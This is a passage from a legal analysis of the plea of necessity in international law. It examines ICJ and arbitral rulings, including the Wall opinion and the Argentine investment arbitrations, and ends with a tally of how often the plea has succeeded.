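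The judges also left open whether the plea was available at all. Some of the treaties that Israel had broken contain their own provisions for emergencies. The judges remarked that "it might be asked" whether a State could also rely on a general plea of necessity, but said they did not need to consider the question. Lawyers overstate paragraph 140 when they cite it as proof that these treaties either exclude or allow the plea. The judges also did not discuss whether the wall seriously harmed an essential interest of the Palestinians or whether Israel had contributed to the emergency.

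The finding on the route is open to criticism because the judges had little evidence about individual stretches of it. Thomas Buergenthal, the American judge, voted against the main conclusions for that reason. He thought Israel might have been able to justify some segments of the wall, and that the ICJ lacked the facts to rule this out. One defence of the opinion is that a State relying on necessity has to prove it, and Israel chose not to take part. That would be a good answer in an ordinary lawsuit, but it is weaker here because Israel had neither agreed to the advisory proceedings nor pleaded necessity.

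Nine days earlier, Israel's own Supreme Court had used maps to examine the same issue for about 40 kilometres of the barrier north-west of Jerusalem, on a petition by the Palestinian village of Beit Sourik. The judges compared the army's route with one proposed by a group of former security officials, and found that the army's route gave little extra security and did far more harm to the villagers. They accepted that the army had real security reasons, but struck down most of the orders for that section. Although they applied a rule of proportionality under the law of occupation, not Article 25, their comparison is an example of a thorough inquiry into alternatives.

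### Tribunals that doubted the plea

By 2004 the ICJ and ITLOS had both treated necessity as an established ground. Arbitrators had been less sure in the earlier Rainbow Warrior case. In 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship Rainbow Warrior in Auckland harbour, killing a photographer. New Zealand jailed two of the agents, Alain Mafart and Dominique Prieur, then handed them over to France under a 1986 settlement. France promised to keep them on the Pacific island of Hao for three years and not to remove them without New Zealand's consent. It took Mafart to Paris for medical treatment in December 1987 and brought Prieur home in May 1988, when she was pregnant and her father was dying, and it returned neither of them to Hao.

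France relied mainly on distress, the ground that covers danger to people in an official's care. In 1990 the arbitrators accepted that Mafart's medical emergency might have excused his removal, but not France's failure to return him once the emergency was over. They found no excuse for Prieur's removal. They discussed necessity only to distinguish it from distress, and in doing so called the Commission's draft article on necessity controversial.

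The arbitrators did not rule on necessity because France did not need the plea, so their doubts about it had no effect on the result. Those doubts do not reveal a general hostility to emergencies. The arbitrators were fairly generous about distress, which they extended from danger to life to serious danger to health, but they objected to letting a State break its promises to protect its own interests.

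The Libyan Arab Foreign Investment Company's case against Burundi comes closer to a test. The company held shares in a joint holding company in Burundi, and the government had taken measures that stopped it from helping to run the business. Burundi argued that the company's participation had become objectively impossible. In an award of March 1991, published in 1994, the arbitrators rejected force majeure and then considered necessity on their own initiative. They quoted the Commission's draft article in full but would not endorse it, and found that Burundi's measures did not appear to be the only means of protecting an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril.

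The tribunal thus rejected Burundi's defence under the only-way test without having accepted the rule behind it, so "accepted in principle only" would overstate the award. The award does show that a tribunal can reject a plea on this condition without deciding whether the rule is customary law, which may be why judges rely on the condition so often.

### An emergency on the San Juan River

In 2015 the ICJ considered an emergency argument close to a plea of necessity. In 2010 Costa Rica had begun to build a road about 160 kilometres long, much of it beside the San Juan River on its border with Nicaragua. It did not first assess the environmental effects on Nicaragua, as international law requires where a project may cause significant harm across a border. Costa Rica argued that it needed the road urgently in case of a confrontation, because Nicaraguan troops had occupied a disputed area near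 the mouth of the river.

Costa Rica did not need to admit a breach, because it claimed that the duty contained an exception for emergencies. The judges did not decide whether such an exception exists. They found no emergency that justified skipping the assessment, for three factual reasons. The road would take years to finish, so it could have no immediate effect on the crisis. Costa Rica had not shown an imminent threat of fighting in the regions the road crossed. Work was already under way when Costa Rica declared its emergency in February 2011.

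These reasons would have applied equally to a plea of necessity. The last is a useful check on any government's account, because a State that really acted out of necessity will usually have said so beforehand. Hungary did somewhat better on this point, since it had commissioned studies before abandoning the dam.

| Case | Act that the judges examined | Lawful alternative they named | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
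| Libyan company v. Burundi, 1991 | Measures against a foreign shareholder | None | Failed on the facts; principle left open |
| Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros, 1997 | Stopping work on joint dams | Gravel, water treatment, more water for the wetland, talks | Accepted in principle only |
| Saiga (No. 2), 1999 | Enforcing customs law far out at sea | None | Accepted in principle only |
| Wall opinion, 2004 | Building a barrier inside the West Bank | A different route, by implication | Accepted in principle only; Israel had not pleaded it |
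| San Juan River road, 2015 | Building a road without an environmental assessment | None | Undecided; Costa Rica relied on an exception to the duty |

Judges rarely name the lawful course a State should have taken, and they do not have to, because the State bears the burden of proof. In practice a government must identify the alternatives itself and explain why each would have failed. None of the governments in the table is known to have persuaded the judges that it had done this.

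### Is the standard of proof too high?

*Necessity 20 Years On* (Paddeu and Waibel 2021) argues that judges have made the plea almost impossible to win. It makes three criticisms, drawn mainly from awards by investment tribunals. Judges rely on hindsight when they should take the position of the State at the time. They demand a degree of proof that no State can supply in many situations of risk and uncertainty. And the only-way test is unrealistic for large crises such as pandemics and financial collapses, because a government facing one always has several possible policies. The paper concludes that the plea has not given States a significant safety valve, the function Manton claims for it.

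The charge of hindsight does not fit the 1997 judgment well. The judges asked what Hungary could establish in 1989, and they relied on what its own scientists wrote that June. They did not use measurements taken after the river was diverted in 1992, although these might have shown which side had predicted the effects correctly. They were perhaps less careful to avoid hindsight about alternatives, since it is easier to think of tipping gravel into the river eight years later. But Hungary had time to consider that option, because it took more than five months to move from suspending work at Nagymaros to abandoning it.

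The criticism about proof is much stronger. A requirement that a distant harm be "certain and inevitable" excludes most of the dangers that cautious governments worry about, because science usually provides only probabilities. Since informed experts often disagree about such dangers, the International Law Commission's 2001 commentary tolerates some uncertainty if the State has clearly established the peril "on the basis of the evidence reasonably available at the time".

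This answers the complaint about hindsight, because it fixes the date at which judges must assess the evidence. It only partly answers the complaint about proof, because the Commission did not explain how a peril can be both clearly established and uncertain. The most sensible reading is that a State must prove the risk but not the outcome. But in the same paragraph the Commission excluded perils that are "merely apprehended or contingent", and a risk is by definition contingent on something.

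The two texts may give different results in a hypothetical case where astronomers agree that an asteroid has a one-in-ten chance of striking a populated region in five years. A State wants to deflect it with a nuclear explosion in space, which a 1963 treaty forbids, and its engineers say they must launch within months. The plea fails under the 1997 wording because the impact is neither close nor certain. It may succeed under the Commission's wording, because the evidence clearly establishes a grave risk and nobody can remove the remaining uncertainty before it is too late to act.

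A court would probably find a way to accept such a plea if the State had first sought the other treaty parties' agreement and found no lawful method that would work. It could treat the agreed calculation as proof of the peril, and the closing launch window as the reason the State had to act at once. Hungary could offer neither, because its Academy had no estimate of how likely the damage was, and the five years of monitoring it asked for could have begun while the two governments still controlled the dams.

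## Argentina's financial crisis: the same plea accepted and rejected

The complaint that judges have made necessity almost impossible to plead comes mostly from awards against Argentina. Its economy collapsed in 2001 and 2002, and the government's emergency measures broke promises to foreign investors, many of whom began arbitrations. Argentina pleaded necessity repeatedly, and tribunals reached opposite results on nearly identical facts.

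### From the gas licences to the Emergency Law

In the 1990s Argentina tried to end years of instability by selling State industries and, under a 1991 law, fixing the peso at one US dollar. In 1992 the government split the State gas monopoly into ten companies and licensed each to transport or distribute gas. To attract foreign buyers, it promised that the companies could calculate their tariffs in dollars, convert them into pesos when they billed customers, and adjust them every six months in line with US producer prices. It also promised not to freeze the tariffs, and not to change the basic rules of a licence without the company's consent. The American company CMS bought almost 30 per cent of one pipeline operator, according to *CMS v. Argentina* (2011), a case summary from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD). Three other American companies, Enron, Sempra and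 LG&E, also bought into the industry.

Martinez's *Understanding the Debate Over Necessity* describes how commodity prices later stagnated, borrowing became more expensive, the dollar rose, and Brazil, Argentina's main trading partner, devalued its currency. The fixed exchange rate kept Argentina from devaluing in response, and Argentina made its position worse by increasing public spending. In 2000 the gas companies twice agreed to postpone their tariff increases, and in August an Argentine court suspended the second agreement.

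By 2001 Argentina's government could not repay its foreign creditors. In July it cut State salaries by 13 per cent. Savers withdrew about $1.3 billion from the banks in November, and in December the government froze their accounts. Protests turned deadly, and the country had five presidents in two weeks. A quarter of the workforce was unemployed, 44 per cent of the population lived at or below the poverty line, and hospitals ran short of imported medicines. Output fell by 4.4 per cent in 2001 and by a further 10.9 per cent in 2002.

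On 6 January 2002 Argentina enacted an Emergency Law that abolished the fixed exchange rate, converted dollar tariffs into pesos at one for one, and ended the adjustments for US prices. The peso then lost about two-thirds of its value, so a pipeline company that had charged one dollar now received pesos worth roughly 34 cents.

The investors could sue because their home States had signed investment treaties with Argentina that allowed arbitration. *Adjudging the Exceptional at International Law* (Kurtz, 2008) reports 46 known claims against Argentina by the end of 2007, of which 44 arose at least partly from the crisis. Many went to three-arbitrator tribunals under the rules of the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body.

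### A treaty clause and a rule of custom

Argentina defended itself against American investors by pleading necessity under customary law and by relying on Article XI, the emergency clause of its 1991 investment treaty with the United States. Under Article XI, the treaty does not stop either State from taking measures "necessary for the maintenance of public order", for fulfilling its duties regarding international peace, or for protecting "its own essential security interests".

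| | Article XI of the treaty | Article 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Obligations covered | Those in the US-Argentina treaty | Any international obligation that does not exclude the plea |
| Interests protected | Public order, international peace, the State's own essential security | Any essential interest |
| Danger | No stated threshold | Grave and imminent |
| Alternatives | The measure must be "necessary" | The act must be the only way |
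| Serious harm to another State's essential interest | Not mentioned | Bars the plea |
| Substantial contribution | Not mentioned | Bars the plea |
| Effect | The measure does not breach the treaty | The breach is not treated as wrongful |

The most important difference between a treaty exception and the customary plea of necessity is that an act covered by the exception does not breach the treaty. Suppose a State promises in a treaty to admit its neighbour's fruit, except where it needs to keep out plant disease. If it turns back an infected cargo, it has kept its promise. Without the exception, it would have broken the treaty and would need an excuse from customary law.

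Kurtz sets out three ways of relating the clause to the customary plea. The first treats them as the same thing, so a State must satisfy Article 25 to use Article XI. The second gives the clause priority as a special rule agreed by the two States. The third, which Kurtz prefers, separates them by function, as in the fruit example. An arbitrator first asks whether the clause applies, and turns to Article 25 only if the State has breached the treaty. This approach fits the ILC's division between primary and secondary rules. It also explains why treaty drafters would write an emergency clause, since Article XI would add nothing if it only repeated custom.

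Argentina also claimed the right to decide for itself whether the clause applied. Its expert, Anne-Marie Slaughter, argued more moderately that a tribunal should check whether the State had acted in good faith. CMS's expert, José Alvarez, argued that arbitrators had to examine the emergency for themselves. The CMS tribunal agreed with Alvarez, reasoning that States usually say so in the treaty when they want to make this decision themselves. The main world trade agreement, for example, lets a State take security measures "which it considers necessary", but Article XI contains no such words.

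### CMS: a severe crisis with several ways out

The CMS tribunal, chaired by the Chilean lawyer Francisco Orrego Vicuña, issued its award in May 2005. According to the text published by ICSID, Argentina argued that outside forces had caused most of the crisis and that converting contracts into pesos was the only measure that could have protected its economy. CMS replied that the crisis, though severe, was not a grave or imminent peril and had mostly domestic causes.

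The arbitrators accepted that preventing a major breakdown might be an essential interest, and that the danger of total collapse justified government action. But they refused to excuse the breach, because such situations came in "many shades of grey" and this one was not severe enough. Later in the award, they wrote that the crisis "did not result in total economic and social collapse".

The tribunal confused a peril with its outcome, which the ICJ had kept apart in Hungary's case. If only a total collapse counts, a government that acts in time to prevent one loses its plea because it succeeded. The tribunal made a better point that other countries had come through crises by renegotiating and postponing their obligations without abandoning them, but that concerns the alternatives to breach, not how serious the danger was.

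The economists who gave evidence disagreed about the alternatives. Some defended the government's measures, and others suggested adopting the dollar outright or paying direct subsidies to the people and industries in trouble. The tribunal declined to say which policy would have been best. It held that it only had to decide whether there was one way to respond to the crisis or several, and the plea failed because there were several.

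The tribunal read the only-way test literally, and the ILC's commentary gives that reading some support. But an alternative must be able to protect the interest. The tribunal did not ask whether a government that could not repay its foreign creditors had the money for subsidies, or whether adopting the dollar would have stopped the run on the banks. A list of policies economists have proposed is weak evidence that any of them would have worked in January 2002.

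The tribunal also found that Argentina had contributed substantially to the emergency. It accepted that the crisis had both domestic and foreign causes, as it thought most economic crises do, but traced the domestic ones to the 1980s and to government policies of the 1990s. It named no particular act as the substantial contribution. The fixed exchange rate is the obvious candidate, but CMS had invested partly because of it. Article 25 does not prevent an investor from profiting from a policy and later citing it against the State, but an arbitrator should at least explain why a policy that attracted the investor was also a fault that deprived the State of its excuse.

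After rejecting the customary plea, the arbitrators turned to Article XI. They agreed it could cover an economic crisis, but in effect applied the conditions of Article 25 again and rejected this defence too. They ordered Argentina to pay $133.2 million, about half of the $261.1 million CMS had claimed. The crisis still affected the sum, because the arbitrators assumed it would have reduced gas sales even if Argentina had kept its promises.

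### LG&E: excused for seventeen months

LG&E, which held shares in gas distributors, challenged the same tariff measures as CMS under the same treaty, and it also won on breach. In an October 2006 decision published by ICSID, the arbitrators found that Argentina had broken specific promises to the company and treated it unfairly. But they did not find the measures arbitrary, writing that they "may not have been the best" but that the government had not taken them lightly.

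The arbitrators then held that a state of necessity had existed from 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003. The start coincided with the freeze on bank accounts, and they tied the end to Néstor Kirchner's election as president. In *Necessity in International Investment Arbitration*, Reinisch (2006) described the decision as a departure from CMS and asked whether the split had been necessary.

The arbitrators considered unemployment, poverty, the failing hospitals, the deaths in the streets and the fall of successive governments together as a single peril, and rejected the argument that "essential security interests" meant only military ones. They also treated the question of alternatives differently from the CMS tribunal. They accepted that the government could have drafted its recovery plan in several ways, but found that it had to respond across the whole economy and that any such response had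 to deal with utility tariffs.

This is a more realistic version of the only-way test, since governments always have some choice over the details of an emergency measure. But a tribunal that describes the response broadly enough, as "a recovery plan", can make almost anything look like the only way. The arbitrators should also have asked whether the plan had to treat the gas companies so harshly. A temporary freeze, for instance, might have protected consumers without cancelling the dollar tariffs for good.

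The LG&E tribunal's finding on contribution is the weakest part of its decision. The tribunal held that LG&E had not proved that Argentina contributed to the crisis, but the burden of proof lies on the State that pleads necessity. Argentina might still have won on the evidence if the tribunal had placed the burden correctly.

The arbitrators relied first on Article XI. They said Article 25 could not establish Argentina's defence on its own but supported their reading of Article XI. In their damages award, published by ICSID, they described the measures as justified under both the treaty "and general international law". An advocate can therefore cite LG&E as a case in which the tribunal accepted the customary plea, but only as a supporting ground. In July 2007 the tribunal awarded LG&E $57.4 million for losses outside the excused period.

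### Enron and Sempra: the plea rejected again

Enron had invested in a gas pipeline company and Sempra in two distributors. Orrego Vicuña presided over both tribunals, which issued their awards in May and September 2007. Both rejected Argentina's plea for much the same reasons as the CMS tribunal.

The Enron and Sempra tribunals accepted that the crisis was severe but did not believe that it had threatened the State's existence or become unmanageable. Article 25 does not set so high a threshold. The tribunals reasoned that governments have many ways of handling an economic crisis and that some must have been open to Argentina. On Argentina's own contribution to the crisis, they again found both foreign and domestic causes and held that the domestic ones were substantial. Like the CMS tribunal, they saw no reason to apply Article XI separately once the customary plea had failed. They awarded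 Enron $106.2 million and Sempra about $128 million.

Two arbitrators each signed one decision accepting the plea and another rejecting it, on the same crisis. Francisco Rezek sat in CMS and LG&E, and Albert Jan van den Berg in LG&E and Enron, and neither dissented on necessity. The choice of arbitrators therefore does not fully explain the different outcomes, although Orrego Vicuña chaired all three tribunals that rejected the plea, which makes their similar wording less surprising.

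### Why one award survived and two did not

Investors and States cannot appeal an ICSID award, but they can ask a committee of three new members to annul it for a few serious defects, such as a tribunal's manifest excess of its powers or its failure to give reasons. An ordinary mistake about the law is not enough. Argentina relied on those two grounds against the CMS award, according to the decision reproduced by ICSID.

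The CMS committee issued its decision on 25 September 2007. Its members included Gilbert Guillaume, a former president of the ICJ, and James Crawford, who had steered the ILC's articles to completion in 2001. The committee let the rejection of the plea under customary law stand, because the arbitrators had considered each condition of Article 25 and given reasons, and it could not review whether those reasons were right.

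The committee found two manifest errors of law in the arbitrators' treatment of Article XI, as IISD explains. The arbitrators had assumed that Article XI and Article 25 set the same conditions, and they had never examined whether Argentina met the conditions of Article XI itself. The committee said these errors could have changed the result and that a court of appeal would have had to reconsider the award. But the committee was not a court of appeal, and it found that the arbitrators had not manifestly exceeded their powers because they had applied Article XI, though "cryptically and defectively". The committee annulled a separate ruling about Argentina's promises to investors, but Argentina still owed the $133.2 million.

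The Sempra award followed three days later, too soon for the arbitrators to take account of this criticism, and it contained the same error. In June 2010 another committee annulled the award, holding that the arbitrators had put Article 25 in the place of Article XI and so had failed to apply the treaty at all, which was a manifest excess of powers.

The two committees agreed about the law and the mistake, but disagreed about whether applying the wrong test counts as applying a clause badly or as not applying it. Either view is defensible, but the difference was worth more than $100 million to Argentina. The CMS committee's view fits the limited purpose of annulment better, since almost any serious misreading of a clause can be described as a failure to apply it.

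The Enron committee went further in July 2010, because it set aside the arbitrators' treatment of Article 25 itself. It found that on both alternatives and contribution they had adopted the opinion of an economist called by the investors instead of answering the legal questions. Economists can say what other policies existed. They cannot say what "only way" means in Article 25, and the committee listed the points that the arbitrators had needed to settle:

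- whether the words exclude every conceivable alternative, or only those that would involve a lesser breach of international law or none;
- whether an alternative counts if it is much less likely to work;
- whether a tribunal should judge the choice by what the government could reasonably have known when it made it;
- whether a State contributes to a crisis only through some fault, or also through well-meant policies that turn out badly.

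Anyone judging a plea of necessity has to answer these questions. The committee did not answer them, because it had no power to decide the case. It probably exceeded its powers anyway, since the Enron arbitrators had reasoned about each condition much as the CMS arbitrators had, and the CMS committee had treated such reasoning as beyond its power to review.

The annulments in Enron and Sempra removed the rulings against Argentina's plea without replacing them, so both cases are undecided under the labels used here. Nobody reviewed the acceptance of the plea in LG&E because, according to Martinez, the parties agreed in August 2011 to suspend the annulment case.

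### Continental Casualty: the clause read on its own terms

Continental Casualty, an Illinois insurance company, owned an Argentine business that insured employers against workplace accidents. Argentine rules required the business to keep most of its investments in the country, and it held bank deposits, treasury bills and government bonds. The bank freeze, the conversion into pesos and the government's default all reduced the value of those assets, according to ICSID's *Decision on the Application for Partial Annulment of Continental Casualty Company* (2011).

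The Continental Casualty tribunal gave its award in September 2008, a year after the CMS annulment committee had separated Article XI of the investment treaty from the customary plea of necessity in Article 25. The tribunal also kept the two apart, deciding the case under Article XI without needing Article 25. It readily found that the breakdown of late 2001 threatened both public order and Argentina's essential security interests. It also held that a State need not wait for total collapse before it acts, which corrects the main fault in the CMS tribunal's reasoning on peril.

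The arbitrators took their reading of "necessary" from world trade law, which has a similar exception. Under that reading, a measure can be necessary without being indispensable. Arbitrators weigh how much it contributes to its aim and ask whether the State had a reasonably available alternative that would have achieved the same aim with less harm to its treaty obligations. They found no such alternative to the bank freeze or the conversion into pesos. In considering whether Argentina had contributed to the crisis, they noted that the International Monetary Fund and foreign governments had praised its policies for much of the 1990s, and they declined to condemn those policies with hindsight.

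The arbitrators rejected the plea for one measure. In December 2004 the government offered to exchange the treasury bills for about 30 per cent of their original value, on condition that the holders gave up their other rights. By then the economy had been growing for two years, and the arbitrators saw no emergency that required such terms. They awarded Continental $2.8 million.

Both sides applied for partial annulment. Continental complained, among other things, that the tribunal had not decided its claim for losses that continued after the emergency ended. Argentina challenged the ruling on the treasury bills. The annulment committee dismissed both applications in September 2011. Two of its three members had presided over the Enron and Sempra annulments.

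In October 2011 a majority of the tribunal in El Paso v. Argentina, another energy case under the US treaty, did not follow Continental on contribution. The majority held that Argentina could not use Article XI because the country had substantially contributed to the crisis. The clause does not mention contribution, so the majority took the condition from general international law. A State should not profit from its own wrong, but a mistaken economic policy is not a wrong against investors. The majority's reading would also let arbitrators use general principles to restore conditions that the treaty's drafters left out.

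### Urbaser: the plea without a treaty clause

Most of Argentina's other investment treaties have no clause like Article XI, so Argentina usually had only the customary plea against European investors, and that plea generally failed. The tribunal in EDF v. Argentina, for instance, rejected it in 2012 because Argentina had contributed to the emergency and had not put things right afterwards.

The exception is the case brought by Urbaser, a Spanish shareholder in a company with a concession to supply water and sewerage in part of the province of Buenos Aires. The Emergency Law hit the company's tariffs as it had hit the gas companies', and the province later ended the concession. In December 2016 the tribunal accepted that Argentina had taken its emergency measures in a state of necessity. The Spanish treaty contained no emergency clause, so the acceptance could rest only on customary law.

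The case is nevertheless a less valuable precedent than it looks. The arbitrators found that the concession had failed mainly because the company had not carried out its investments. They also found that Argentina had treated the investors unfairly during the later renegotiation, but awarded them nothing. Argentina would therefore probably have paid nothing even if the plea had failed, and a lawyer who relies on the case should say so. The plea still counts as upheld, because the arbitrators found that Argentina met the conditions of Article 25 on the facts.

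| Case | What the tribunal decided about the emergency | Legal basis | Sum awarded | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMS, 2005 | Rejected | Article 25, carried over to Article XI | $133.2 million | Annulment committee criticised it but left the sum standing |
| LG&E, 2006 | Accepted for nearly 17 months | Article XI, with Article 25 in support | $57.4 million | Annulment case suspended by agreement |
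| Enron, 2007 | Rejected | Article 25, carried over to Article XI | $106.2 million | Set aside in 2010 |
| Sempra, 2007 | Rejected | Article 25, carried over to Article XI | About $128 million | Set aside in 2010 |
| Continental, 2008 | Accepted, except for the treasury bills | Article XI alone | $2.8 million | Both annulment applications dismissed |
| Urbaser, 2016 | Accepted | Article 25 alone | None | Award stands |

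Continental counts as a successful emergency defence but not as a successful plea of necessity. The tribunal found that, except on the treasury bills, Argentina had complied with the treaty, so it had no breach for necessity to excuse.

### Why the same crisis produced different answers

The tribunals largely agreed on the facts, and all of them accepted that the crisis was severe. They split partly because they applied different legal tests, since Article XI was harder to use before a tribunal that required Argentina to satisfy Article 25 first. But the difference in tests cannot explain the whole split, because the LG&E tribunal thought Argentina met Article 25 as well.

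How specifically a tribunal asked about alternatives mattered more. A tribunal that asks whether Argentina had to adopt this exact set of measures will nearly always answer no, while one that asks whether it had to do something about utility tariffs may well answer yes. Article 25 does not specify how narrow the question should be. A tribunal should start from the breach, because that is what the State wants excused, and ask whether Argentina could have protected public order without breaking this promise to these investors, or by breaking it for a shorter time. None of the tribunals that judged the gas tariffs pursued that question far.

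The rule that a state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the crisis raised a similar problem. Every large economic crisis has some domestic causes, so a tribunal that looks only for causes will always find a contribution. The CMS tribunal nearly conceded this when it said that most such crises have both domestic and external causes. The rule makes more sense if it bars the plea for a government that created the danger recklessly or carried on after clear warnings, but not for one whose reasonable policy went wrong. Argentina's case is hard to decide under that version. International praise for its policies supports its plea, at least for most of the 1990s, but its public spending rose while its exchange rate was fixed, which weakens the plea.

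Kurtz finds a deeper cause in what the arbitrators thought investment treaties were for. The CMS tribunal reasoned that the treaty was plainly designed to protect investors in times of economic difficulty, so only something close to catastrophe could override it. This is a serious argument, but it gives no weight to Article XI, which the two governments wrote into the same treaty. Kurtz also suggests that Argentina may have hurt its case by claiming to be the only judge of its own emergency, which may have pushed arbitrators towards the strict conditions of customary law as a safeguard.

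### What an accepted plea leaves owing

Article 27 of the ILC's articles applies to all six circumstances precluding wrongfulness. Paragraph (a) preserves the duty to resume performance when the circumstance ends, and paragraph (b) preserves "the question of compensation for any material loss" caused by the act. Suppose a treaty obliges State A to supply State B with electricity every day, and necessity lets A cut the supply throughout March. Under paragraph (a), A must reconnect B on 1 April. Paragraph (b) leaves open who bears B's losses from March.

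Under the LG&E decision, Argentina had to restore the tariff promises or compensate the company once the emergency ended on 26 April 2003, and it did neither. Domestic court injunctions had blocked the government's attempts to raise tariffs through renegotiation, but a State is responsible under international law for its courts as well as its ministers. The end date is open to argument because it marks an election rather than an economic change, and witnesses in the CMS case thought the crisis was already easing by the end of 2002. For a continuing obligation such as a tariff, moving the date by a month changes the compensation owed.

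Continental's losses were harder to fit into this scheme, because the government converts a bank deposit into pesos only once. If the treaty allowed the measure on the day the government took it, the measure does not become a breach when the crisis ends. A State that relies on a treaty emergency clause may therefore leave the investor with a permanent loss.

The tribunals contradicted one another on compensation for the emergency period. The CMS tribunal held that Argentina would have had to pay even if its plea had succeeded, because otherwise one State's investors would bear the whole cost of saving another State's essential interests. The LG&E tribunal held that LG&E should bear its own losses for those months because necessity exempted Argentina from liability. That reasoning is circular, since the question is whether a State that escapes liability for a wrong must still pay compensation.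 The Enron and Sempra tribunals said that if the parties could not agree on compensation, the tribunal hearing the dispute should decide, but they named no rule to guide that decision.

The EDF tribunal held that a State could not claim necessity if it neither restored the earlier position nor compensated the investor. The annulment committee agreed because necessity is by nature temporary. That reasoning conflates the two paragraphs of Article 27. The temporary nature of necessity explains why a State must resume compliance once the emergency ends, but not whether it must compensate for losses suffered during it.

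In 2007 the CMS committee correctly pointed out that Article 27(b) does not create a duty to pay or try to specify when one exists. A tribunal that orders payment therefore needs another legal source, such as a term of the treaty or a rule of custom. None of the tribunals that discussed a customary duty cited any State practice for it. They asserted the duty, denied it, derived it from the plea itself or listed old cases.

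The old cases are weak evidence on compensation. In 1894 a Nicaraguan general seized two tugboats from the American banana traders Orr and Laubenheimer to move troops against a rebellion, and in 1900 an arbitrator ordered full compensation. But Nicaragua had already agreed to drop its denial of liability, so the arbitrator only had to fix the amount. The payment in the Orinoco award looks like ordinary compensation for expropriation. In the Caroline affair, Lord Ashburton's original letter to Webster said that compensation "might perhaps have been admitted" if the boat had been innocently employed, but he withdrew the letter and sent a version without that passage.

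Governments have not shown much support for a duty to compensate either. Only about a dozen have expressed a view, and they disagree. When they commented on the ILC's drafts, Germany, Russia and the United Kingdom accepted that such a duty could arise in cases of necessity. France rejected it for every circumstance precluding wrongfulness, and Chile rejected it for necessity. In litigation, Hungary and Slovakia accepted the duty in the Danube case, while Argentina and Zimbabwe denied it.

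Customary international law therefore does not currently require a State to pay compensation whenever its plea of necessity succeeds. Such a duty would often be fair, and it would discourage weak pleas, because a government that had to pay either way would gain less by claiming an emergency. But international law does not usually make States pay for lawful acts, and a tribunal needs a rule to justify an exception. Such a rule is easier to find where the act takes someone's property, because the law on expropriation already requires payment and a plea of necessity does not obviously remove that requirement.

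## How often the plea has succeeded

Judges and arbitrators upheld the plea of necessity in four of seventeen rulings between 1797 and 2025. Two of the four are Umpire Plumley's awards of 1905, which are doubtful examples, and the other two arose from Argentina's financial crisis. No ruling between States since 1945 has upheld the plea. The success rate ranges from 7 to 36 per cent, depending on what counts as a plea and what counts as a success.

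### What counts

- One plea is one State's defence before one tribunal. Argentina's plea counts again in each arbitration, but later decisions in the same arbitration add nothing. Where no tribunal was involved, one incident counts as one plea.
- A ruling counts if the judges or arbitrators tested the facts against necessity, even on their own initiative. If a court heard a dispute but never reached necessity, the case belongs with the acts that no court ruled on.
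- Claims commissions that two governments set up by treaty count as rulings between States.
- A plea that succeeded for only part of the period counts as upheld.
- An annulled award leaves the plea undecided. The CMS award still counts as a failure, because the annulment committee left its ruling on Article 25 in place.
- Awards that rest only on a treaty emergency clause form a separate group. LG&E stays in the main count because the arbitrators also relied on Article 25, though only for support.
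- Incidents that a State could have defended as necessity, but did not, stay in the table with a note.

### Zimbabwe, Egypt, Bolivia and a late Argentine award

Zimbabwe's plea failed in two cases over its seizure of commercial farms. In Funnekotter v. Zimbabwe (2009), brought by Dutch landowners, the government never explained why an emergency had stopped it from paying for the land. In von Pezold v. Zimbabwe (2015), it argued that it could not safely resist the demonstrators who had occupied the estates. According to Viñuales's *Defence Arguments in Investment Arbitration*, the arbitrators found that the danger was to the ruling party rather than the State, that keeping order was the job of the police, and that the government had helped instigate the occupations.

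Unión Fenosa v. Egypt (2018) concerned a plant that liquefied Egyptian gas for export and lost its supply. Egypt pleaded necessity, citing the upheaval after its 2011 revolution, but the tribunal rejected the plea and ordered Egypt to pay about $2 billion.

In South American Silver v. Bolivia (2018), Bolivia pleaded necessity for taking back a company's mining rights. The tribunal held that the plea could not excuse a failure to pay for the property. That is sound, because a need to take property does not remove the duty to pay for it.

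Argentina lost again in 2025, in a case over electricity tariffs that the American company AES had begun in 2002 and the parties had suspended from 2006 to 2019. Wolters Kluwer's *AES v. Argentina ICSID Award* reports that the tribunal ordered Argentina to pay $715.9 million. The tribunal rejected the customary plea because Argentina's earlier policies had contributed to the crisis and the government could have considered other responses. It rejected the defence under the treaty clause largely because most of the measures came after May 2003, which earlier tribunals had treated as the end of the crisis.

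The AES tribunal followed the reasoning in Sempra fifteen years after a committee had annulled that award. The committee had annulled it for misusing the treaty clause, so the tribunal was free to rely on what the award said about customary law. Because an annulled award can still influence later tribunals, some lawyers would count Enron and Sempra as defeats for the plea.

### The record

| Plea | Forum | Interest at stake | Outcome | Condition it failed |
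|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rulings between States* | | | | |
| Neptune, 1797 | Jay Treaty commission | Food supply | Accepted in principle only | Only way |
| Venezuelan railway, 1905 | French-Venezuelan commission | War budget | Upheld (doubtful) | – |
| Orinoco, 1905 | French-Venezuelan commission | Peace with Colombia | Upheld (doubtful) | – |
| Russian Indemnity, 1912 | Arbitral tribunal | Ottoman finances | Accepted in principle only | Peril; only way |
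| Danube dams, 1997 | ICJ | Environment, drinking water | Accepted in principle only | Peril; only way; contribution |
| Saiga, 1999 | ITLOS | Customs revenue | Accepted in principle only | Peril; only way |
| Israel's wall, 2004 | ICJ (advisory) | Safety from attacks | Accepted in principle only; not pleaded | Only way |
| *Investors' claims* | | | | |
| Libyan company v. Burundi, 1991 | Arbitral tribunal | – | Failed, principle left open; not pleaded | Only way |
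| CMS, 2005 | ICSID | Economy | Accepted in principle only | Peril; only way; contribution |
| LG&E, 2006 | ICSID | Economy, public order | Upheld | – |
| Enron, 2007 | ICSID | Economy | Undecided (annulled) | – |
| Sempra, 2007 | ICSID | Economy | Undecided (annulled) | – |
| Funnekotter, 2009 | ICSID | Public order | Accepted in principle only | Only way |
| EDF, 2012 | ICSID | Economy | Accepted in principle only | Contribution; no restoration afterwards |
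| von Pezold, 2015 | ICSID | Public order | Accepted in principle only | Interest; peril; only way; contribution |
| Urbaser, 2016 | ICSID | Economy | Upheld | – |
| Unión Fenosa, 2018 | ICSID | Energy supply | Accepted in principle only | Conditions not proved |
| South American Silver, 2018 | Arbitral tribunal | Public order | Accepted in principle only | Plea not open |
| AES, 2025 | ICSID | Electricity supply | Accepted in principle only | Only way; contribution |
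| *Treaty clause alone* | | | | |
| Continental, 2008 | ICSID | Public order, security | Clause covered most measures | – |
| El Paso, 2011 | ICSID | Public order, security | Clause did not apply | Contribution |
| *No ruling on necessity* | | | | |
| Chichester, 1829 | Diplomacy | Defence against Spain | Tolerated | – |
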